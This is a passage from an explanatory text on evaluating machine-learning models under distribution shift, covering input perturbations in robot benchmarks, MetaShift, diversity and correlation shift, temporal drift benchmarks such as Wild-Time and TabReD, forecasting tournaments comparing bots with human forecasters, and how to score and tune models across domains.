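The naive model helps show how hard the test scenes are, because its only input is the car's own past movement. Deleting bystanders can't affect it, but its error still rose by 12% on the crowded scenes. Those scenes must therefore be harder or less familiar in some other way, which probably explains part of the other models' rise too. On the held-out roads, the naive model's error fell, presumably because straight roads are easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain AutoBot's 37% rise there. Smaller differences between models are weaker evidence, since each model was trained only once per split.

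### Altering the inputs

The most direct way to change a distribution is to alter the inputs and keep the labels. ImageNet-C (2019) adds effects such as noise and blur to ImageNet photos. A blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat, so nobody has to label the photos again.

Robot benchmarks now do this in much more detail. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 42 kinds of change to the LIBERO benchmark. Of these, 22 are in place when the robot starts, such as a moved camera, and 20 happen while it works, such as an obstacle appearing in its path. The goal and the test for success stay the same. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applied the changes to 40 tasks, which gave 1,648 valid variants, and checked every variant in six rounds of review involving nearly 20,000 videos.

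The success rates of the 17 policies tested fell by an average of 25 to 42 percentage points when the change came before the task began, and by 17 to 33 points when it came during the task. Which timing did more harm depended on what changed. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 6% of the time when the camera moved before the task and 61% when it moved during the task. When the container or surface where the object had to be placed moved, LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time if the move came before the task and 29% if it came during the task.

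A weakness of this method is that developers can train for a published list of changes. The builders gave the policy π0.5 extra training, half of it on demonstrations that included ten of the changes. On tasks left out of this training, its success rate rose from 20% to 96% with obstacles, but only from 8% to 21% with camera changes. The obstacle test can still show whether the skill transfers to new tasks, but no longer how the policy performs under a new kind of change.

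### Thousands of small sets

Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, got far more domains out of one collection, Visual Genome, by using its existing labels. Visual Genome has over 100,000 photos, each with a list of the objects in it. For every class, such as "dog", they made a separate set for each kind of context, such as dogs with frisbees or dogs on grass. They discarded the smallest sets, which left 12,868 sets across 410 classes, with an average of about 200 photos per set.

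A photo of a dog with a frisbee on grass belongs to two sets, so a builder has to remove any training photo that is also in the test. The overlaps are useful too, because they give a measure of distance. For sets X and Y,

overlap = (photos in both) / (photos in the smaller set)

Liang and Zou treat this as the strength of a link between two sets. They assign each set a position so that strongly linked sets are close together, and measure the distance d between positions. Because the positions depend on all the links, two sets can be close without sharing many photos.

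In one experiment, models learned to tell cats from dogs. The training cats were always on sofas or beds, and the test consisted of 129 photos of dogs with shelves. Only the training dogs varied:

| Distance d between training and test dogs | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 84.4% |
| 0.71 | 60.5% |
| 1.12 | 35.7% |
| 1.43 | 24.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 24% has probably learned that an indoor setting means a cat, because the more distant training dogs were rarely indoors. Increasing the distance therefore made the test dogs less familiar and also created a spurious correlation in the training data.

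### Realism and control

Real sources offer the most realism and the least control, while altered inputs offer the reverse. Re-splitting and small annotated sets are in between because the photos are real but the builder decides how the training and test data differ.

Controlled, artificial shifts help researchers find causes, and the findings sometimes carry over to real ones. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred photos improved performance on naturally blurry ones. But they also cite models that coped with artificial corruptions and not with a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

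A benchmark made only of controlled datasets can miss poor performance on realistic ones. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-4o, without training them on the tasks. On five controlled datasets the models averaged 82%, about the same as a small conventional network that had been pretrained and then trained on each task. On three realistic datasets they averaged 32%, against 62% for the small network. Part of that gap arises because the realistic tasks are more specialised.

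### New features and broken correlations

A benchmark with many distributions can still miss one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where the test data contains features absent from training, from correlation shift, where familiar features are paired with different labels. If the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, then photos of cows on snow are a diversity shift and photos of camels on grass are a correlation shift.

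To measure these, they set aside the features that determine the answer, such as the animal's shape, and look at the others, such as the background. Write z for a value of these other features, y for an answer, and p and q for probabilities under P and Q. Then

diversity shift = ½ · Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

where the sum covers every z that occurs under only one of the two distributions, and

correlation shift = ½ · Σ [ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| ]

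where the outer sum covers every z that occurs under both, and the inner one covers the possible answers. For continuous features, the sums over z become integrals. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the square root keeps rare features from counting for much.

The farm photos, P, and the photos from the dry country, Q2, each have equal numbers of cows and camels. Grass and sand each appear in half the photos from both places, so the diversity shift is 0. On grass, the share of cows falls from 95% in P to 5% in Q2 and the share of camels rises by as much, so the differences add up to 1.8. The differences on sand also add up to 1.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 0.9. If every test photo showed snow instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

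Real photos don't come with a list of irrelevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which distribution an example came from, and apply the formulas to the features it learns. Most of the datasets they measured have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Terra Incognita and the five-hospital data have mainly diversity shift, and ColoredMNIST has mainly correlation shift.

A benchmark that tests for only one kind of distribution shift can miss failures under the other. A model that relies on grass when there is any, and on shape otherwise, will do well on snow and badly in the dry country. A model that has learned animals' shapes only in daylight may do well in the dry country and badly on infrared photos.

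The evidence on whether success with one kind of shift carries over to the other is mixed. Ye and colleagues compared 15 specialised training methods with ERM and found that most beat it on no more than one kind. Jeon and colleagues found that methods that help with one shift tend to help with others. The results may differ because the two studies compared different methods. The most effective ones in Jeon and colleagues' study were pretraining and data augmentation, which are not designed for a particular shift. If that explains the difference, a benchmark builder can't assume that a specialised method that passes one kind of test will pass the other.

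Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that they tested only diversity shift. They removed connected regions from 40 tabular datasets, using a search that made the splits progressively harder, and tested models on the removed regions. A model that adds up smooth curves lost less performance than LightGBM, a popular tree-based model. This result is useful for understanding how models fill gaps in the data, but it gives no reason to expect the same advantage when a spurious correlation reverses.

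The images that reversed the line in Terra Incognita suggest that a dataset with mostly diversity shift can also hide a correlation shift in a minority of its items.

### Several changes at once

Jeon and colleagues studied combinations of changes by choosing training images according to several labels at once. In dSprites, a collection of simple drawings, the task is to name the shape. They created three kinds of shift by making colour go with shape in 99% of the training images, making some colours rare, or leaving some out. The test images contained every combination equally often. The full study covered 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test sets.

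Accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts grew. But a spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts together, and adding them to it made almost no difference. This comparison relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. Accuracy may also have little room to fall further. A model that relied entirely on colour would name a third of the test shapes correctly, which is no better than guessing, so another shift could hardly make it worse.

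*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports more dramatic effects. One pair of changes alters how an object fits into its container and what the object looks like. If the two caused failures independently, the success rate with both would be the product of the separate rates:

| Policy | Changed fit | Changed appearance | Product | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 66% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 65% | 12.5% |
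| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 63% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 73% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 87% | 12.9% |

The builders conclude that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably carry over to combinations. However, the combination behind these figures may have made most of the tasks impossible. Five different policies all score close to 12.5%, which is what a policy would score if it always succeeded at one of the eight test tasks and failed the other seven. The review of 1,648 variants doesn't rule this out, because those variants appear to contain one change each. Two other combinations that include the changed fit give similar scores, while a resized object on a new tabletop leaves success between 74% and 83%.

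42 changes make 861 possible pairs, too many to check by hand. This is another reason to include real sources, which already contain the combinations that occur in practice.

### Test sets in reserve

To get strong evidence that a model has learned a task, a benchmark builder can do more than add a few shifts. The training data should be varied, the validation data more varied, and the test data as different from both as the task allows.

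Suppose the task is to read a program and describe what it will do when it runs. An ordinary benchmark might use only Python, and a model could score well on it after learning only the habits of certain Python programmers. A better benchmark would use Python and C++ for training, Lisp for validation, and only Java for testing. A model that does well on Java has probably learned something about how programs work. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may understand programs in general but not know Java.

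Java also may not be the most distant choice. Its syntax is close to C++'s, whereas Lisp looks very different from all three other languages. Swapping Java and Lisp would probably make the test harder, and would keep the developers from using the most unusual language to choose their settings.

If developers keep adjusting a model and checking it on Java, Java becomes another validation set. They end up with a model that suits Java, and the test no longer measures how well the model generalises to new distributions. The remedy is to prepare several distant test sets, use a few of them sparingly, and keep the rest in reserve.

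A benchmark needs many domains to keep some in reserve. The code dataset in WILDS has 8,421 repositories, easily enough to set aside several groups of them. A dataset with five hospitals that uses three for training, one for validation and one for testing has none left to reserve. Testing on each domain in turn also leaves none.

### What still belongs to the task

The builders of a benchmark decide which data belongs to the task. Java programs belong if the task is to describe programs in any language, but not if it is to describe Python programs. For the Python task, the most distant fair test is Python code in a very different style, written for different purposes. Builders can define a task so narrowly that the test is almost i.i.d., or so broadly that no model could pass. It would help if they wrote down the task's limits before seeing any scores, so that they couldn't adjust them to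 suit a favourite model.

Ye and colleagues assume a shared labelling rule, which can serve as a formal criterion. The features that determine the answer must occur in both training and test data, and must lead to the same answer in both. Most simple Java programs would pass, since loops and additions work much as they do in Python. But suppose a program creates two separate strings that both read "cow" and compares them with ==. The result is true in Python and with C++'s standard strings, but false in Java, where == checks whether they are the same object. A model that answers "true" has generalised sensibly from Python and C++, so the builder should drop this item or supply a Java manual.

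Someone still has to judge which features determine the answer. Santurkar and colleagues instead showed annotators two unnamed groups of training photos and asked them to sort test photos into the groups. The annotators did only slightly worse on unfamiliar breeds than on familiar ones, so the two halves of the data seem to belong to one task. However, the annotators had already seen plenty of dogs, and they chose between two groups at a time, while the models chose among at least 13. The study is therefore better evidence that the test is fair than it is a basis for comparing people directly with models.

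Success by a single model can also show that a test is possible to pass. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* altered the timing of the robot's control, two of the 17 policies succeeded 72% and 87% of the time, which suggests the test wasn't broken even though the other 15 succeeded at most 5% of the time.

A case that fails the formal criterion can still matter to users. If a hospital's pathologists label tiny clusters of tumour cells differently from the pathologists who labelled the training data, a benchmark of generalisation should leave out patches with such clusters or report results on them separately. But a hospital testing a detector for its own use has to include them.

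## Testing against change over time

A test on this year's patients may be out of date by next year. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. The model did very well in 2008, but its estimates in 2013 were double the true figure.

A benchmark builder can treat each year as a domain with its own distribution, just like a hospital or a camera. But years come in order, and a deployed model is used on data from after its training, so a realistic benchmark uses earlier years for training and later ones for testing. Neighbouring years tend to be more alike than distant ones, so the benchmark can also measure how quickly accuracy changes over time. A detector that loses one point of accuracy a year can stay in use much longer than one that loses five.

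The years that matter most to a buyer are in the future, so although someone can request slides from a sixth hospital, nobody can yet collect slides from 2030. Having only past years to test on also undermines the prediction interval for a new domain, which assumed that the tested domains were roughly a random sample. If accuracy has been falling steadily, next year's accuracy will probably be well below the average of past years, which is where the formula centres the interval.

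### Gradual, sudden and recurring drift

One task in Wild-Time is to predict a research paper's field from its title. "Neural network attack" was at first a computer security phrase, but over the years it became more common in machine learning. Because of this gradual drift, a model trained on old titles will slowly get worse at classifying such papers.

Drift can also be sudden. Yao and colleagues trained a model to predict how strongly candidate drugs bind to their targets, using data from 2013–2016. Its predictions for 2017–2020 had a correlation of 0.36 with the true values, compared with 0.72 when the training data covered all the years. Performance dropped abruptly in 2017, the first test year. Either the data changed then, or each year's new molecules differ so much from earlier ones that any cut-off would produce a drop. Repeating the test with other cut-off dates can distinguish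 between these explanations.

Recurring drift comes and goes, as the seasons do. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a model on weather data from October to April and tested it on May to August. It picked the right one of nine precipitation levels 46.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model trained on data from all the months, so the change of months made little difference. But the data covers only about a year, and a test needs to include the same season at least twice to distinguish a seasonal change from a lasting one.

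### A fixed cut-off or a stream

The simpler of the two main protocols trains a model up to a cut-off date and then leaves it alone:

1. Put the data in order of date and choose a cut-off.
2. Hold out some items from each period before the cut-off, typically 10%, for an in-distribution score.
3. Choose the model's settings and train it, using only data from before the cut-off.
4. Test the finished model separately on each later period.
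5. Report the average over the later periods and the worst of them.

The other protocol moves through the data as a stream:

1. Train on the first period.
2. Test on the next period, or the next few, before the model has trained on any of their data.
3. Update the model with the next period's data.
4. Move forward one period and repeat until the data runs out.
5. Average the results.

Wild-Time's streaming evaluation tests the model after each period on the next K periods, and the score is the average accuracy across all these tests. K is ten years for a collection of school portraits and three for news headlines. The "worst" score averages the lowest accuracy from each K-period window, so one very bad year can still have little effect on the score if most years are ordinary.

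In a stream test, the correct answers for one period are available in time for the next update. This is realistic for predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 15 days, but a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. If labels arrive late in practice, the test should delay the updates by the same amount.

### What a random split hides

Suppose a hospital has slides from six years, during which its staining slowly changed. One detector trains on a random selection of slides from all six years, and another trains only on slides from 2019–2021. These invented figures show their accuracy on slides that neither has trained on:

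| Test year | Random split | Dated split |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90% | 90% |
| 2020 | 90% | 90% |
| 2021 | 90% | 90% |
| 2022 | 90% | 87% |
| 2023 | 90% | 83% |
| 2024 | 90% | 78% |

The random split shows no decline in accuracy, even though the table lists each year separately. Its detector was trained on other slides from 2024 before it was tested on the 2024 test slides. No detector in use at the end of 2021 could have been trained on such slides. The dated split shows accuracy falling faster each year, which its average over the three later years, 82.7%, would not show.

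Random splits can also reveal information about the test answers during training. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use random splits even for data on bike rentals and electricity markets, where records close together in time depend strongly on one another. A model can then estimate how many people rented bikes at 3 p.m. from the figures for 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on the same day.

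### How much accuracy time costs

Yao and colleagues used a fixed cut-off as the main protocol for Wild-Time's six tasks. The figures below are percentages. They show accuracy for five tasks and, for deaths in hospital, the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived.

| Task | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off | After, with training on all periods |
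|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from US school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Topic of a news story, from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

The last column helps show whether the later items were simply harder. For five of the tasks, most of the drop disappeared when the training data covered all the periods, so difficulty can't be the main cause. This check may overstate the models' performance, because the later test sets contain every item from their periods and probably overlapped with the combined training data. For hospital returns, however, training on all periods made predictions for the later patients worse, so the drop from 73.0% to 61.3% is not good evidence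 of drift.

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the average from these figures is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the earlier score. Even that is probably more than a typical cut-off would produce, because Yao and colleagues tried cut-offs that put between 40% and 80% of the data in training and kept the one with the largest drop. They also excluded datasets without a substantial drop, such as the weather data. Wild-Time is therefore useful for comparing methods under drift, but it can't show how often drift is this harmful.

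Scores also varied more between training runs after the cut-off. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the score for predicting deaths was 0.6 points before the cut-off and 9.0 after it. For the school portraits it rose from 1.4 to 6.2. Three runs are very few, but the copies of ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, agreeing on ordinary photos and disagreeing on pixelated ones.

Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with time. Models trained on portraits taken up to 1970 did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on photos from 1981–1986, so a larger gap in years doesn't guarantee a larger distribution shift.

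### Dated splits can change the ranking

Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks for tables of records. Leaving aside those with other problems, 53 probably drift because their records were collected over time, but only 15 include the dates needed to test for this. They therefore assembled eight dated datasets from industry, with tasks such as predicting house prices and how long a restaurant will take to cook an order.

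They then compared four methods on three dated splits and three random splits of each dataset. Both kinds of split had the same training and test set sizes, and they ran each method 15 times per split. On six datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the dated splits than on the random ones. It may be less robust to drift, or it may have been exploiting leaks between neighbouring dates in the random splits.

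TabR, a network that looks up similar rows in the training data before it makes a prediction, beat a plain network at predicting cooking times and insurance sales when the data was split at random. In Rubachev and colleagues' main results, where the data is split by date, TabR did slightly worse than the plain network on both tasks. They suggest that old rows become less useful as the data drifts, but they have not tested this explanation.

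Some models also vary much more between runs than others. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) gives standard deviations for the same eight datasets. On the dated split of the dataset for predicting whether a shopper will redeem an offer, the standard deviation was 0.0109 for a network called SNN and 0.0005 for XGBoost, so a gap of 0.01 between two SNN runs could easily be chance.

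### Four years of census data

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which time mattered little. The researchers built five prediction tasks from a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 distributions. Miller, one of the researchers, later presented this work as a response to narrow, static benchmarks.

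Ding and colleagues trained a tree-based model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, using national data from 2014, and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the gap between how often the model predicted a high income for white and for Black people stayed almost constant. When they trained on one state and tested on another, both accuracy and this gap changed unpredictably, so location mattered more than time for this task.

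Four years is a short period, though. About 76% of people earned less than $50,000 in 1994, compared with about 63% in the 2018 dataset. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but a model trained in 1994 would still have faced a considerable label shift by 2018.

Researchers who want to study change over time with this data need to choose their comparisons deliberately. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains changes in a model's average prediction, pairs distributions such as Texas in 2015 and Michigan in 2017. It randomly samples 50 of the 32,385 possible pairs per task. Only 510 pairs compare a state with itself in another year, so a random sample of 50 would include fewer than one such pair on average.

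### Fresh items

Another problem with old test data is that a new model may already have trained on it, so some benchmarks keep adding new items. One is *FutureEval*, run by the forecasting website Metaculus. Every four months, Metaculus starts a new tournament in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. One question in early 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter.

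In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that fresh test items are no longer enough, because developers don't need to see the items if they have a description of the distribution. They can pay for data that fits the description, or have language models transform existing data to match it, and then train on that. shash42 concludes that developers can optimise for any benchmark fairly easily unless its distribution keeps drifting unpredictably.

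Fresh items prevent sample overfitting but not distribution overfitting. The essay gives no experiments showing how easy distribution overfitting is, but the argument is plausible, and the four tiny robot policies trained for SimplerEnv are an example. Forecasting questions have regularities too. Metaculus's standard prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice in general, but a developer could also tune that weight to suit the questions Metaculus tends to ask.

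Optimising for a distribution is harmless if the distribution is as broad as the task. For example, a bot that gets better at every kind of forecasting question has become a better forecaster.

### Has the model changed, or the test?

Scores from different dates are hard to compare if the test keeps changing. For example, when Ding and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of model on census income data from one year at a time, it scored 86.4% for 1994 and 80.8% for 2018. But answering "no more than $50,000" for everyone would have scored about 76% in 1994 and 63% in 2018. The model made about 43% fewer errors than that baseline in 1994 and 48% fewer in 2018, so by this measure it did slightly better on the newer data.

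Forecasting has no such simple baseline. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The solution is to have forecasters of known ability answer the same questions. In a simple model, the scores in one season are

bots' score = A_bots − D + V_bots

humans' score = A_humans − D + V_humans

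where A is ability, D is how difficult the season's questions are for everyone, and V is how well those questions happen to suit one side. Subtracting one score from the other removes D.

In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer 99 of the 297 questions in the bot tournament, and hid their forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two teams question by question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average difference for each season, where a negative number means that the Pros did better:

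| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead in summer 2026 had a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The change since spring was not statistically significant either, but the bots had clearly caught up a great deal since 2025.

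A change in the kinds of question could in principle have caused this. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and these may suit bots more or less than yes-or-no questions do. But between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots improved on all three kinds:

| Kind of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
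| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The bots would have gained at least 12 points with any fixed mix of these three kinds of question, so a change in the mix can't explain most of the 19-point improvement. The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions in spring.

The comparison also assumes that the Pros are about equally good every season. If they improve, perhaps by using AI themselves, the bots' progress will look smaller than it is. An old model would be a cheaper reference than ten professionals, but its knowledge would be more out of date each season, so its score could fall for that reason or because the questions got harder.

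The human forecasts also have to be recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers another benchmark that compares models with human forecasters. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that another round with human superforecasters would merely "reset the clock" on a fundamental flaw. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also points out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, a limitation of any test that has to produce results every few months.

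### Withstanding drift and adapting to it

A model can stay accurate under drift because what it learned still holds, or because it keeps learning. Metaculus's results don't distinguish between these two explanations. The language model inside a bot may stay the same all season, but the bot reads the latest news before it answers, so its score measures how well the whole system uses new information.

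To test whether a frozen model withstands drift, the evaluator has to fix everything at the cut-off date, including any search tool or database the model uses. Yao and colleagues cite work by Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models were worse at predicting text written after their training period, and worse still the later the text was written. Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and a search tool could hide the same weakness in a current model.

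The evaluator should also report how long before the test each model's training data ends. The company FutureSearch compares forecasting models with training cut-offs from June 2025 to May 2026, and notes that the more recent ones have an advantage because their training data covers more of the news from spring 2026. If one model's training data ends a year earlier than another's, a difference in their scores may be weak evidence of which model withstands drift better.

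A test of adaptation has to let the model update. Its rules should state what new data the model receives, whether the data includes correct answers, how late it arrives and how much computing an update may use. Comparing the updated model with a frozen copy shows how much the updates help. shash42 wants evaluators to measure how efficiently models adapt from small amounts of experience. Evaluators could do this by testing a model after it has received 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled items from the new period.

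Giving recent data more weight doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues trained models on one period after another up to the cut-off, so that the latest data had the most influence. Compared with ERM, this raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. None of the 12 alternatives they tried was consistently better than ERM.

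Which test matters more depends on whether the user can update the model after buying it. Suppose detector A falls from 85% to 83% over two years without updates. Detector B falls from 88% to 75%, but returns to 88% after training on 200 newly labelled slides. A hospital should choose B if its pathologists have time to label slides, and A if it can't update its software.

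## How to score a model on several distributions

A benchmark with several distributions gives each model several scores, and a hospital still has to pick one detector. Let a_d be a model's accuracy in test domain d, with D test domains in all, and let a_P be its accuracy on held-out items from the training distribution. Researchers usually report one or more of four numbers:

average: ā = (1/D) · Σ a_d

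worst domain: the smallest a_d

spread: s = √( Σ (a_d − ā)² / (D − 1) )

gap: a_P − ā

These can disagree about which model is better. Here are two invented detectors, tested at four hospitals that supplied no training data:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out slides from the training hospitals | 96% | 88% | A |
| Hospital 1 | 91% | 72% | |
| Hospital 2 | 90% | 72% | |
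| Hospital 3 | 89% | 92% | |
| Hospital 4 | 70% | 92% | |
| Average of the four | 85% | 82% | A |
| Worst of the four | 70% | 72% | B |
| Spread | 10.0 | 11.5 | A |
| Gap | 11 | 6 | B |

A buyer who expects to be typical of these hospitals should look at the average and choose A. A regulator approving one detector for all four might prefer B. But B's small gap is not a reason to choose it, because the gap is small only because B does so much worse on the familiar slides. A detector that guessed at random would have no gap and almost no spread, so neither number is much use without the average.

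The average here weights every hospital equally. If hospital 4 supplied half of the patches and the others a sixth each, accuracy over the pooled patches would be 80% for A and 85% for B, and the ranking would reverse. Benchmark designers should therefore state which average they use.

The worst score tends to be too low, because it usually comes from a domain where chance lowered the score. If a model is truly 80% accurate in every domain and each domain has 100 test items, the standard error is 4 points. The worst of ten domains will then typically score about 74%, and the worst of a hundred about 70%. With many small domains, a low percentile of the scores is safer. For the product reviews in WILDS, where each user is a domain, Koh and colleagues report the accuracy that 90% of users reach or exceed. They use the plain average for the hospitals, the worst region for the satellite images,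 and the weaker of the urban and rural results for a dataset on mapping poverty.

Sampling error also inflates the spread when domains are small, which matters to anyone using it to predict the score at a new hospital.

### Is the new data harder?

A low score can have more than one cause. A model that scores 32.8% on satellite images of Africa and 55.3% on those of the Americas may generalise badly to the African images, or land use in Africa may be harder to recognise from above, whatever data the model trained on.

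Write A(P→Q) for the accuracy of a model trained on P and tested on Q. The usual gap then splits into two parts:

A(P→P) − A(P→Q) = [ A(P→P) − A(Q→Q) ] + [ A(Q→Q) − A(P→Q) ]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, and the second is the drop in score caused by the shift. Koh and colleagues illustrate the difference in difficulty with a model that has to find heads of wheat in photos of fields. The training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained on North American photos would score lower on them than a model trained on European photos scores in Europe.

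The second bracket needs a model trained on Q, which takes a lot of labelled data from Q. Koh and colleagues describe five reference scores, most of them compromises:

| Reference | Trained on | Tested on | Data from Q needed for training | Example: reference score, then shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Q | Q | As much as the original training set | None in WILDS |
| Mixed-to-test | P and Q | Q | Enough to replace part of the training set | Satellite images, worst region: 48.6%, 32.3% |
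| Train-to-train | P | P | None | Lymph node patches: 93.2%, 70.3% |
| Average | P | All groups together | None | Toxic comments, average and worst group: 92.2%, 56.0% |
| Random split | P and Q, shuffled | P and Q, shuffled | Whatever share the shuffle puts there | Molecules, average precision: 34.4%, 27.2% |

Only the first two keep the test distribution fixed, so only they separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of Q. For the satellite images, adding data from the later years to the training set raised accuracy in the worst region by 16 points, so difficulty can't explain that part of the shortfall. The full effect of the shift may be larger, since a model that has to fit both P and Q may do worse on Q than one that specialises in it. Koh and colleagues also found that the difference between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years than the training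 images, which is more evidence that the problem isn't simply that African images are hard.

A train-to-train comparison works well if there are many domains and the training domains are chosen at random. The wildlife photos come from hundreds of cameras, so photos from the training and test cameras should be about equally difficult. The breast cancer data has only one test hospital, and its slides could be harder than the rest. They can't be much harder, though, because some of the models that Miller and colleagues tested were 95% accurate on them.

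Koh and colleagues also found a large performance gap between groups, which distribution shift did not cause. They used records of stops by New York police under the "stop-and-frisk" policy, and the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance varied greatly by race and location. But training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, and those groups, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, made up more than 90% of the stops. The researchers suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They left the dataset out of WILDS.

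A difference like that matters just as much to the people it affects. Someone deciding whether to use the satellite model in Africa needs to know the 32.8% figure, whatever caused it. The reference score helps in choosing a remedy, because more varied training data can reduce the drop in performance from a shift but may do little about noisy labels.

Reference scores also help in judging a new training method. Koh and colleagues ask developers to report accuracy on both P and Q, because a method can raise accuracy on Q merely by raising accuracy on P. In the earlier example, the line predicts 81.5% on Q for a model that scores 90% on P, and 87.5% for one that scores 95%. A method that moves a model from the first pair of scores to the second gains six points on Q, but the model is no more robust than the line predicts. If the model scored 95% on P and 90% on Q instead, the extra 2.5 points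 would be its "effective robustness", though a buyer would benefit equally from all 8.5 points gained on Q.

### Choosing the settings

In an i.i.d. benchmark, developers can choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate, using a validation set from P. In domain generalisation, they shouldn't have a validation set from Q.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing a model's settings. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out items from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average on the domains left out, and then retrains on all the training domains. The third uses held-out items from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, but it indicates roughly how much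 a better choice of settings could help.

They built DomainBed to run the comparison. It had seven image datasets and nine methods: ERM and eight that were meant to improve on it. For every method and test domain they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The average accuracy on unfamiliar domains was:

| Source of validation items | ERM | Eight specialised methods |
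|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 65.5–67.2% |
| Training domains, each left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.1–64.7% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 68.2–69.4% |

No specialised method beat ERM by as much as one point, however Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. The researchers attribute ERM's performance to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and note that the other methods might improve with the same changes.

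These averages cover seven very different datasets, and ColoredMNIST accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows. On that dataset, where the link between colour and label reverses, ERM scored 52.0% with the first way of choosing and 34.2% with the second. This drop accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which ERM's average fell.

ColoredMNIST also gives the strongest evidence for a specialised method. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features that make the same classifier the best one in every training domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, about the same as ERM. With the oracle, it scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ERM. A model that uses colour usually does well on validation items from the training domains, so those items are a poor guide to which settings will make it ignore colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method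 is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

WILDS instead supplies a validation set from separate domains, such as a hospital used for neither training nor testing. Koh and colleagues found that choosing settings on this set worked at least as well as choosing them on data from the training domains. They suggest that their results differ from DomainBed's partly because WILDS has many more domains. When there are only three art styles to train on, leaving one out for validation removes a third of the variety in the training data, and that style may have little in common with the one in the test.

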